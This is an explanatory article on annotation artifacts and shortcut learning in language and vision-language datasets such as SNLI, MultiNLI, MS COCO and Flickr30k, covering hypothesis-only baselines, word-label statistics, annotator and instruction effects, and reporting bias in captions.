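# Annotation Artifacts and Shortcut Learning in Multimodal Datasets

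## What annotation artifacts and shortcuts are

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from the way people wrote or labelled the data and helps predict the label. A shortcut is a rule that works on a dataset without requiring the ability that the dataset's makers wanted to teach or test. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build and use datasets, traces many shortcuts back to annotation artifacts.

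Annotation artifacts and shortcuts occur in datasets of every kind. In multimodal datasets, which combine text with images or video, the wording of a caption or question may be enough to guess the label. A vision-language model, which takes both kinds of input, can then score well without using the picture, so its score is a poor measure of how well it handles images.

### Who supplies the picture, the words and the label

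One photograph in MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, shows a horse-drawn cart piled with hay. One of its captions is "A horse carrying a large load of hay and two people sitting on it." According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models (Vo, 2026), the standard caption set covers about 123,000 images, each with five captions written by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

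Question-answering datasets involve more people. Suppose a worker writes the question "Is anyone sitting on the hay?" for this picture. In VQA v2, a widely used set of questions about images, ten people answer each question. Their answers, here presumably "yes", serve as the label, and a model's answer gets full marks if it matches at least three of the ten. In other datasets, the label is the name of an activity or the correct option in a multiple-choice question, where the wrong options are called distractors.

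Whoever writes the instructions adds nothing directly to the finished item, but decides what annotators see, what they have to write and which examples they read first. Each of these decisions can introduce patterns into the data. Annotators reuse stock phrases across many different items, and Vo adds that they may respond differently under time pressure. Questions also contain patterns. For example, "yes" is often the right answer to a question that begins "Do you see a ...", probably because people tend to ask about things they can see.

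### The main terms

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that arise because the framing of a writing task affects what crowdworkers write. They studied text-only datasets in which each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On one dataset, a simple classifier that received only the second sentence was right about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

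The standard reference on shortcuts is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a small neural network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended one. The network learned the position rule, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing on images without it.

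Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by this kind of failure, as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but badly on data that differ systematically. This is somewhat narrower than the definition at the top, because it takes a suitable second test to expose the rule, and it leaves open which test is suitable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers. In 44%, the objection to a correlation was that it fails to carry over to new data, and in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task. Only 12 papers used a causal definition. Researchers seldom specify which new data they have in mind, and no correlation holds in all conceivable data. Defining a shortcut by the intended ability avoids that difficulty, but someone has to state what that ability is.

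Visual grounding means basing an output on what the image or video shows. A model that doesn't do this usually relies on a language prior, an expectation about the answer based on the text alone. This prior may come from an artifact, as with the "Do you see a ..." questions, or from general knowledge, such as the fact that bananas are yellow.

A blind baseline is a model that researchers train or test without the image or video, to find out what the text alone reveals. It is one kind of partial-input baseline, in which the model receives only part of what the task is supposed to require. Geirhos and colleagues mention a model that answered questions about a film without ever receiving the film. A model's blind score is its accuracy on a visual benchmark without the visual input, and the vision-blind gap is its normal score minus its blind score. A high blind score shows that the text contains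 usable clues, but it does not by itself show that the clues are artifacts or that a model with access to the visual input relies on them.

### A criterion in symbols

Let T be the whole text of an item, V its image or video, and Y its label. P(Y) is the share of each label in the whole dataset, and P(Y | T) is its share among items with a given text. In a task that should require V, the text alone helps predict the label when P(Y | T) is far from P(Y).

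In a hypothetical dataset of 100 pictures of a person with a horse, annotators labelled 90 "riding" and 10 "leading". The text mentions the horse but not what the person is doing. A rule that outputs "riding" whenever the text contains the word "horse" is right 90% of the time. On a balanced test set, with 50 pictures of each action, the same rule is right 50% of the time, the same as random guessing.

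If the dataset contained only the horse pictures, every item would mention a horse, so P(Y | T) would equal P(Y) and the 90% would reflect only the imbalance in labels. Adding 100 pictures, also invented, of a person with a donkey, 10 labeled "riding" and 90 "leading", balances the labels. Now P(riding) = 0.5, whereas P(riding | horse) = 0.9 and P(riding | donkey) = 0.1. Always giving the same answer scores 50%. The best rule that uses only the text picks the most common label for each text. Its accuracy is the sum, over all texts t, of P(t) × max P(Y | T = t), which here is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90%, or 40 percentage points more than always giving the same answer.

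Testing whether a given model uses the shortcut requires changing the picture. Let f(T, V) be the model's output for text T and picture V. The tester keeps T and replaces V with a picture V′ that has a different correct label. A model that uses the shortcut gives f(T, V′) = f(T, V). In the horse example, the tester replaces a photograph of a rider with one of somebody leading a horse by a rope, and the output remains "riding". One such pair is weak evidence, because a model that cannot distinguish the two scenes would make the same error. Over many pairs, the errors of a model that uses the shortcut should tend towards the label the text favours, which is "riding" for horses and "leading" for donkeys. Vo mentions a similar risk with caption words such as "playing" and "riding".

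Whether text predicts the label and whether the output stays the same when that text changes are separate parts of the criterion. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the difference with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, in which a parameter α sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise and sushi with complaint. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 90% at α = 0.8, the same as in the horse example. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review leaves its verdict unchanged. The word predicts the label without affecting it, and the association could reverse in a city with better sushi.

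Conversely, if negated phrases such as "isn't" appear equally often in good and bad reviews, "isn't" alone does not predict the verdict, even though deleting it from a sentence flips the verdict. Words that are uninformative individually can also be informative in combination, so T has to stand for the whole text.

Gardner and colleagues argued that in language tasks every simple correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Eisenstein objected that almost every word correlates with some label, including words like "amazing" that are relevant to the label, so statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, and someone who knows the task must do it. The criterion above also depends on such knowledge, because whether a task "should require V" cannot be calculated from the dataset.

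### What is not an artifact

Artifacts differ from label noise in that they can occur even when every label is correct. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any single example incorrect; the problem is that the sample contains too many examples of certain kinds. If most of 100 horse pictures show riding, the word "horse" will predict "riding" even when all 100 labels are right. Random labeling mistakes would weaken this pattern, but systematic ones can create an artifact, as would happen if annotators marked every horse picture "riding" without checking.

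Leaked test items are questions or pictures that were already in the training data, so a model may reproduce the stored answer to that particular item. An artifact also helps with new items, as long as they come from the same writing process. New questions written by the same workers under the same instructions would therefore remove the benefit of a leak but not the benefit of an artifact. The distinction is less clear for near-duplicates because, as Vo notes, a model can succeed by matching text when test questions share almost all their wording with training examples.

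Hallucination is an output error in which the model mentions something that the picture does not contain. One measure that Vo describes is the share of objects named in a caption that are absent from the image. A language prior can cause such errors, for example when a model adds a rider to a picture of an empty saddle. But a shortcut often produces a correct answer, as it does in 90 of 100 cases in the horse example, and counting hallucinated objects will not detect the shortcut in those cases.

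Real-world regularities are the hardest patterns to separate from artifacts. Cows, for example, do mostly stand on grass, so annotators did not create that correlation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many opportunities for shortcuts come from such natural relationships. A model that detects grass will classify most cows correctly but miss a cow on a beach. A shortcut can therefore exist without an annotation artifact, and a dataset can contain artifacts that no model uses.

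It is sometimes reasonable to rely on a correlation that isn't causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but brightness would still be a reasonable basis for predicting the tide. That is enough for someone who only wants a forecast, but not for a test of whether a model can recognise high water in a photograph.

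### The surfboard case

Most people pictured with a surfboard are surfing, so a dataset that links the word "surfboard" to the label "surfing" may reflect a fact about surfboards rather than an artifact. One way to decide is to ask whether the link would remain if other people collected the data under other instructions.

Two studies of text datasets tried parts of this. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a model on examples written by some annotators and tested it on examples written by others. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of unseen annotators than on a random split of the same size. In a related experiment, they moved a small portion of one prolific annotator's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, so those questions had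 not simply been harder. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like those above, testing on unseen annotators made little consistent difference.

MNLI contains artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and it labeled more than half of the examples correctly. Always guessing the most common label would get about 35% right. When all the workers share a habit because they were given the same task, removing it requires changing the instructions as well as the workers.

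In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to write questions for two existing tasks, with and without the original examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, "how long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For questions about what a phrase in a text refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, and the counts measure how questions were worded, not how that wording relates to the answers. Still, the first result is a useful model for the surfboards. Much of the pattern came from the examples, but much of it remained without them, presumably because "how long" is the ordinary English way to ask about duration.

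A similar test for surfboards would have new people collect pictures of anyone with a board, including people waxing one or tying one to a car roof. If most of the pictures still showed surfing, the link between surfboards and surfing would be a regularity, at least in what people do in front of a camera. If the link weakened, the difference would be due to how the first pictures were collected. Some of that difference might arise because photographers seldom take pictures in car parks, and that part would not be an annotation artifact, since no caption or label caused it.

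A model that outputs "surfing" for a photograph of a woman carrying her board across a car park has used a shortcut, wherever the link between boards and surfing came from. The remedy is less obvious, because surfing almost always requires a board. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as the director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary for the label but not sufficient. "Surfboard" is close to the second kind. In the paper's experiments on text, balancing the data did not make a model's performance independent of necessary features, and removing those features from the model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

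## How writing tasks leave clues in text datasets

Gururangan and colleagues predicted about 67% of the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from the second sentence alone. SNLI contains only text, but that text began as photo captions, and researchers later put the photographs back to make a test for vision-language models. SNLI's creators also published the instructions they gave crowdworkers, so readers can compare those instructions with the sentences the workers wrote.

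### From one caption to three sentences

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) took its captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 30,000 photographs with roughly 160,000 captions. Each worker saw a caption but not the photograph, and wrote three alternative captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the finished dataset, the original caption is the premise and each new caption is a hypothesis, labeled "entailment" if it was written to be true, "neutral" if possibly true and "contradiction" if false.

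About 2,500 workers contributed to the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues withheld the photographs from the workers so that the text alone would determine each label. Because workers wrote one sentence for each of the three labels, the labels are almost equally common.

The labels are mostly sound. About a tenth of the pairs were each labeled by four more workers, and at least three of the five people agreed on 98% of these pairs. The agreed label matched the writer's 91% of the time.

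The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" to illustrate all three sentences. The true example was "There are animals outdoors," the one that might be true was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch."

All three example hypotheses have counterparts in the data. Gururangan and colleagues list "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, as the example replaces "dogs" with "animals", and an exact number with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose, like "to catch a stick", or a reason that begins with "because". In a third of the SNLI training data, 81% of the occurrences of "couch" are in contradictions, according to Proebsting and Poliak (2025) in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited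 Text*.

"Nobody" and "sleeping" are strong signs of contradiction. A worker can contradict a caption about skiing, cooking or playing football by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" is also a strong sign, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

### Measuring how much a word gives away

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word is associated with a label. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

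PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Dividing p(word, label) by p(word) gives p(label | word), the share of the word's occurrences that have that label. PMI is therefore the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). This applies the previous section's comparison between P(Y | T) and P(Y) to a single word. A PMI of zero means the word gives no information about that label.

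In the sample that Proebsting and Poliak analysed, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, and 84% of these occurrences are in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of all hypotheses, so a hypothesis that contains "sleeping" is about 2.5 times (0.84 / 0.333) as likely to be a contradiction as one picked at random. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, 1.33.

PMI can exaggerate the importance of rare words. Capitalized "Humans" occurs only 128 times in the same sample, but 95% of these are in entailments, which gives it a PMI of 1.51. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. This lowers the PMI of "Humans" to about 0.64, but that of "sleeping" only to about 1.20.

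Gururangan and colleagues point out that the most revealing words are not very frequent, because workers used many different tricks. Even "sleeping" appears in little more than 1% of the hypotheses. When Proebsting and Poliak restricted a classifier to the ten most informative words, it did only slightly better on SNLI than always guessing the most common label, so a classifier needs many small clues to score 67%.

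Length is one of these clues. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise, which is an image caption. They found that 8.8% of entailments contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels. Neutral hypotheses are longer because they usually need an added detail.

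### Scores from the hypothesis alone

The 67% came from fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and two-word sequences but otherwise ignores word order. Two other classifiers gave similar results. Gururangan and colleagues also ran fastText on MultiNLI (MNLI), whose makers used much the same writing task. As *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes, MNLI took its premises from nine sources instead of a single set of captions. Accuracy was 53.9% on the genres in the training data and 52.3% on other genres, again well above guessing. The more varied premises may have weakened the clues but did not remove them.

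Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same result at about the same time in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using a neural network instead of word counts. Their classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On six of the ten datasets they tested, using the hypothesis alone was significantly more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

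SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a label, showed the largest gains. MPE is a useful comparison because, like SNLI, it uses Flickr30k captions. Each premise consists of four captions of one photograph, and each hypothesis is a simplified version of another caption, either of the same photograph or of a different one. Workers chose the labels but didn't write the hypotheses. On MPE, the classifier scored 42.4%, the same as always guessing the most common label. This comparison isn't conclusive because MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, which gave the classifier far less data to learn from.

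A high score without the premise can also reflect knowledge of the world. On SPR, a dataset with hypotheses generated from templates, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 87% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the most common label. It correctly judged that some experts were sentient in an event and that a campaign was not. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different category of bias, and not strictly wrong as a way of understanding language. In another dataset, the clue was grammar, because automatic word replacement had produced more ungrammatical sentences among the hypotheses that did not follow from the premise.

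Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two to find out how much such clues might have helped models that received both sentences. They put the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly into an Easy set and the rest into a Hard set, then tested three leading models of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, with MultiNLI scores for the genres in the training data.

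| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

These scores are out of date. DIIN was new in 2018, and a year later Geva and colleagues reported 82.9% on MultiNLI with BERT, a language model that soon became standard.

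All three models did 21 to 30 points worse on the Hard sets, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. However, the Hard sets may also be difficult for other reasons, such as disputed labels. In 6.8% of the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues had checked, the agreed label differed from the one the writer intended. The wording of such a pair fits the writer's label, so the hypothesis-only classifier will tend to get it wrong, which puts the pair in the Hard set. If the test set is typical, these disputed pairs could make up as much as a fifth of the SNLI Hard set.

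The Hard scores show that the models did not ignore the premise. A model that made the same predictions as the hypothesis-only classifier would, by definition, score zero on the Hard sets, but these models scored about 70% on SNLI's Hard set. Deleting the Easy pairs would not produce a clean dataset, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

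### The effect of the task

The patterns in SNLI could come from the task, the habits of individual workers or the examples in the instructions. A dataset of short stories provides good evidence that the task alone can produce such patterns.

In the story cloze task, a model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between a right and a wrong ending. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wants her to like him. In the right ending she is charmed and gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy about the rejection. The same worker wrote both of each story's endings. The dataset's makers asked for endings that made sense on their own and checked that nine simple baselines did no better than chance.

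Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories. Its features were sentence length, four-character sequences, and short word sequences with the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their parts of speech, so it relied mainly on style. It was right 64.5% of the time when classifying each ending separately and 72.4% of the time when choosing between a story's two endings. The second figure was only 2.3 points below the best published result.

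Wrong endings were slightly shorter, began with a name more often and contained more negative words such as "hates". Right endings used "and" more often. Each writer produced one ending of each kind, so these differences must come from having to make sense in one ending and avoid making sense in the other, rather than from differences between writers. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the two tasks put people in different states of mind, but they did not test this.

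The writing task also affected coherent endings. When people finished their own stories, their endings averaged 11 words, compared with 8.75 when they wrote a coherent ending for someone else's story. The classifier could tell the two kinds of ending apart with 68.5% accuracy.

In SNLI, the same worker wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels for each premise, so a habit such as using "nobody" for contradictions can appear even if all the workers write in much the same way. Poliak and colleagues add that the task gave workers no incentive to think of less obvious contradictions.

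### The effect of the individual writer

Writers' personal habits matter more when a few people write most of a dataset. According to Geva and colleagues, 380 people wrote the roughly 400,000 MultiNLI examples in their study. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 84 writers for 5,457 examples, and one writer produced 24% of them.

Geva and colleagues trained BERT on each dataset twice, once with the text alone and once with the writer's ID added to each example. Adding the ID raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

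In MultiNLI, the worker identifier probably helped in combination with the wording. Workers wrote a sentence for each label, so a worker's identity alone should reveal little about the label. But if one worker uses "some" mainly in entailments and another uses it for every label, the word is a better clue once the model has the worker's identifier.

A model normally receives no identifier for the writer of an example, but it may be able to recognise the writer from the text. In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether BERT could identify the five most productive writers of each dataset from their examples. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer, and below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

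This agrees with the tests on unseen annotators, where accuracy fell sharply on OpenBookQA but showed no consistent change on MultiNLI. The CommonsenseQA tests were too noisy to be conclusive. Results for five small groups of unseen annotators ranged from 9.5 points worse than a random split to 6.5 points better, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points. The follow-up experiment with productive annotators gave clearer results. Adding some of an annotator's questions to the training data raised accuracy on that annotator's other questions by 10 to 20 points on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

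Individual style is a serious problem in datasets with few writers, but it probably explains few of the artifacts in SNLI, which had about 2,500 writers. A classifier that scores 67% on sentences by that many people must be using habits that many of them share.

### The effect of the instructions

Examples in the instructions are one possible source of annotators' shared habits. The SNLI example closely resembles the data, but this does not prove that annotators copied it. Someone who had never read "There are animals outdoors" might still replace "dog" with "animal", because it is an easy way to write a sentence that must be true. Gururangan and colleagues say only that the example "likely primed" the annotators, and they did not test this by collecting new sentences under different instructions.

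Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without the original examples in a small study of two question-writing tasks. Leaving out the examples reduced one common wording by a little under half and the other by three quarters. Some of the SNLI patterns would probably also have appeared without the example about the dogs.

Instructions to writers may also reduce clues. In COPA, another test of everyday reasoning, a model reads a sentence such as "I put my plate in the sink" and chooses between "I finished eating" and "I skipped dinner". The people who wrote the options were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. When Schwartz and colleagues applied their style classifier to COPA, it scored 53.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They note that COPA's smaller size, 1,000 examples compared with 3,742 for the story endings, could be part of the reason.

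### When language models write the sentences

Dataset makers can now use language models for this kind of writing at much lower cost. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, the SNLI instructions, including the example with the dogs, with only slight wording changes to get output in a fixed format. Each model wrote new hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions.

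The artifacts were stronger in hypotheses written by language models than in those written by crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) report that a BERT classifier given only the hypotheses was right 96% of the time on GPT-4's sentences, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's. The same kind of classifier was right 72% of the time on the crowdworkers' sentences.

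GPT-4 produced the most predictable sentences even though its labels were the most accurate, so poor labels do not explain the predictability. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers' labels. They excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

Much of the predictability came from repetition. To contradict the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness," a crowdworker placed the women in a living room, while GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool." "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which number about 44,500 if the three labels are equally common. "Sitting on a bench" is similarly frequent in Mistral's output. A classifier restricted to ten words was right more than 60% of the time on each model's output, but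 barely beat guessing on SNLI.

The models also reused words from the instructions, where the example of a true sentence begins with "There". That word occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's hypotheses, and 99% of these are entailments, but it is not among the giveaway words in SNLI. Similarly, "catch" is a sign of a neutral sentence in Llama's output, and "couch" is a sign of a contradiction in Mistral's. The models seem to have followed the example more closely than people did, although confirming this would require a second run without the example.

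People and models shared some habits. Both sometimes changed the gender of the person in a caption to contradict it. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models may have encountered SNLI during training and picked up its general style, but Proebsting and Poliak found little evidence of direct copying. For the same caption and label, hypotheses by models and by crowdworkers had an average word overlap of only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a manual review of thousands of examples found that their content differed.

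The set-up probably made the models repeat themselves more. Bowman and colleagues had warned their workers against using the same sentence for many captions. The models could not have followed such a warning, because they wrote for each caption separately, with no record of their earlier sentences. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt and did no filtering, although most makers of such datasets do some. Newer models have since replaced all three models, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current ones.

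Datasets written by hired crowdworkers can still contain text generated by language models. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) that 33–46% of the crowdworkers on a summarisation task had probably used a language model to write their summaries.

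## Stock phrases and reporting habits in image and video captions

SNLI's premises are captions that other crowdworkers had written earlier for the Flickr30k photographs. Those workers were not writing to fit a label, so they had no reason to reserve words like "nobody" for one kind of sentence. Their captions have other regularities, because writers reuse wording from one picture to the next, leave out what seems obvious or unimportant, and sometimes add things that the picture does not show.

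In a captioning dataset, the caption is the label the model learns to produce, so wording that fits many pictures is a safe guess for a new one. Stock phrases and reporting habits also carry over to datasets that reuse captions for other purposes, such as SNLI.

### The COCO instructions

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected just over a million captions for *Microsoft COCO Captions* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a photograph, an empty text box and seven rules. The researchers did not test each rule separately, so the effects in the table are likely but unmeasured.

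| Rule | What it discourages | What it may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all the important parts of the scene | Captions about a single object | Naming the objects that most people notice first |
| Leave out unimportant details | Long inventories | Silence about backgrounds and ordinary properties |
| Do not begin with "There is" | A filler opening | Openings with the object itself, such as "A horse carrying ..." |
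| Leave out possible past and future events | Stories about causes and outcomes | Verbs ending in "-ing" |
| Leave out what a person might say | Invented dialogue | No obvious pattern |
| Give no proper names | Names of celebrities | General words such as "man" and "woman" |
| Write at least eight words | Bare labels such as "a bus" | Padding |

The eight-word minimum conflicts with the rule against describing unimportant details, since a picture of one bus on an empty road may not contain enough important things to fill eight words. In *What's in a Caption?*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022) counted an average of 11.3 words per caption in COCO, compared with 7.0 in MSVD, a collection of video captions. The minimum probably explains part of that difference.

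Chen and colleagues print four sample captions, and three of them use "sitting" to describe their subjects: a bus, a narrow shelf and two people on a load of hay. For the bus and the shelf, the verb makes the caption longer without adding much information. Four captions are too few to show how common this is, but "sitting" also appears in the output of models trained on COCO.

Nine years later, *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) collected 9,018 very detailed descriptions, averaging 217 words. Its guidelines warned annotators against similar openings, telling them to avoid "in this image", "we can see" and "there is a" because these phrases add no visual detail. Garg and colleagues revised the guidelines over several pilot rounds, so they had probably seen such phrases in early drafts, but the rule alone does not show how often annotators used them.

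Annotators who are told not to use one stock opening can still converge on another. The ImageInWords guidelines call for a newspaper-style summary at the start and attention to camera angle and composition. One finished description begins "An eye-level, vertically-oriented, three-quarter outdoor shot features". If many annotators followed this advice in the same way, the dataset has a new stock opening, although its wording depends on the picture.

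### Repetition

People seldom write identical captions for different pictures. In *Language Models for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) checked human captions for 20,244 COCO test images. They found that 99.4% were unique and only 4.8% also appeared among the training captions.

Video captions are somewhat more repetitive. Chan and colleagues measured what share of the captions for each clip were new, rather than copies of another caption for the same clip. The share was 85.3% in MSVD, 92.7% in MSR-VTT, and 100% in VATEX, whose makers deliberately collected captions with more verbs.

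Most repetition involves parts of captions. In COCO, 824 of the 35,341 different words make up 90% of the text. Because a few common words dominate any English text, Chan and colleagues also measured how far one word determines the next. They counted the positions where the preceding word has more than one possible continuation, judging by the rest of the dataset. These made up 54% of positions in COCO, compared with 95% in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia prose.

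That comparison probably exaggerates how formulaic captions are. A word pair that occurs once has only one recorded next word, so a small dataset will look more predictable than a large one. When the measure uses the three preceding words, the two datasets score similarly, at 21% for COCO and 18% for WikiText-103. Chan and colleagues estimate that a ten-word COCO caption involves about 3.5 real choices, compared with 3.7 for ten words of WikiText-103.

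Stock phrases can raise a caption's benchmark score. Researchers often score captioning models with BLEU, a measure of how many of a caption's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the human captions for the same item. One MSR-VTT clip is about a noodle dish. Some people described its prawns, bean sprouts and black chopsticks, but three captions begin with the ungrammatical "there is a woman is". One of these, about "a simple recipe", scores 0.92 against the other captions, while the human average for this clip is 0.40. A captioning model's output, "there is a man is talking about a dish", repeats the grammatical mistake and calls the woman a man, but its score of 0.47 is also above the human average.

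Chan and colleagues also calculated how few training captions could match the best BLEU scores of the time if a program picked the most suitable one for each clip or image. Their paper gives two figures each for MSVD (43 and 58 captions) and MSR-VTT (156 and 197), and one for COCO (1,578). These are best-case results, because the program needs the human captions for each clip or image to identify which choice scores well.

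Devlin and colleagues built a system that captioned images by reusing captions from the training data. For each test image, it found the 90 most similar training images, pooled their 450 captions and selected one that shared a lot of wording with the others. Its BLEU score of 26.0 was slightly higher than the 25.7 of a neural network that composed its own captions. However, human judges rated the copied captions at least as good as a person's in only 27.6% of cases, compared with 34.0% for a third system that also had a BLEU score of 25.7.

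Devlin and colleagues attribute some of this repetition to COCO's images, which its makers collected by looking for pictures of 80 kinds of object. If hundreds of photographs show a plate of food, similar captions may simply be accurate.

### Selective mention

COCO's captioning rules let each writer decide what is important. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared the captions with COCO's object labels, which list what is in each picture whether or not a caption mentions it. The captions omitted the most neglected kind of object in roughly half the pictures that contained it. Many of the omitted objects were small or medium-sized.

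Misra and colleagues counted an object as mentioned if any of a picture's five captions named it, so a single writer must have omitted it even more often. A simple model by Chen and colleagues gives a rough rate, using p for the probability that a writer uses a word when the thing it refers to is in the picture. If writers decide independently, the probability that all k writers leave the word out is (1 − p)^k. With k = 5, this equals one half when p is about 0.13. The real average is probably somewhat higher, because p will be large for a bicycle in the foreground and close to zero for one behind a parked car.

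Chen and colleagues found that when a word applies to an image, caption writers are more likely to use it if it is a noun such as "elephant" or "tennis" than if it is a verb or adjective. Writers describe attributes less often, and they can choose between synonyms when they do. A caption therefore identifies the animal in a photograph fairly reliably but often doesn't mention that the light is bright.

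Writers also leave out properties that are typical of an object. In one of Misra and colleagues' examples, a caption mentions that a Vespa scooter is yellow, but the captions for a bunch of bananas don't mention their colour. A classifier that learns the word "yellow" from such captions underestimates how often bananas are yellow, because the banana picture counts as an example of something that is not yellow.

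Misra and colleagues addressed this by separating two questions, whether something is visible and whether people would mention it:

P(mentioned | image) = P(mentioned | visible, image) × P(visible | image) + P(mentioned | not visible, image) × P(not visible | image)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that yellow is visible in a banana picture with probability 0.98, and that people mention it 5% of the time when it is visible and never otherwise. The probability of a mention is then about 0.05. An ordinary classifier learns only this number. Misra and colleagues trained a network to estimate the two factors separately, using captions alone. Average precision at predicting which words people would use rose from 34.0 to 36.3, and they report that the network's estimates of what was visible also improved when checked against the object labels.

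Selective mention also affects descriptions of people. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) reports that caption writers seem to treat white babies as the default. He sorted the pictures whose captions contain the word "baby" and found 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 black babies. He then searched for phrases such as "white baby" and "Asian baby" and found five pictures of white babies, three of Asian babies and four of black babies, or about 1%, 5% and 11% of each group. The counts are very small, and the search would have missed other wordings, but the contrast between white babies and the rest is large.

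### Unwarranted inference

Chen and colleagues assume in their model that a writer never uses a word unless the thing it refers to is in the picture. Van Miltenburg gives many counterexamples. One Flickr30k photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. The first caption describes roughly that, but the other four describe employees talking about work, a manager discussing job performance, or the woman's boss scolding or criticising her.

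Van Miltenburg sorts such guesses into six groups: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. Annotators described people sitting in a gym as spectators at a game, wrote that a man was fastening a climbing harness "to have some fun", and called a man in a workshop a graphic designer. Van Miltenburg found these examples by browsing part of the dataset, so they show which kinds of guess occur but not how common they are.

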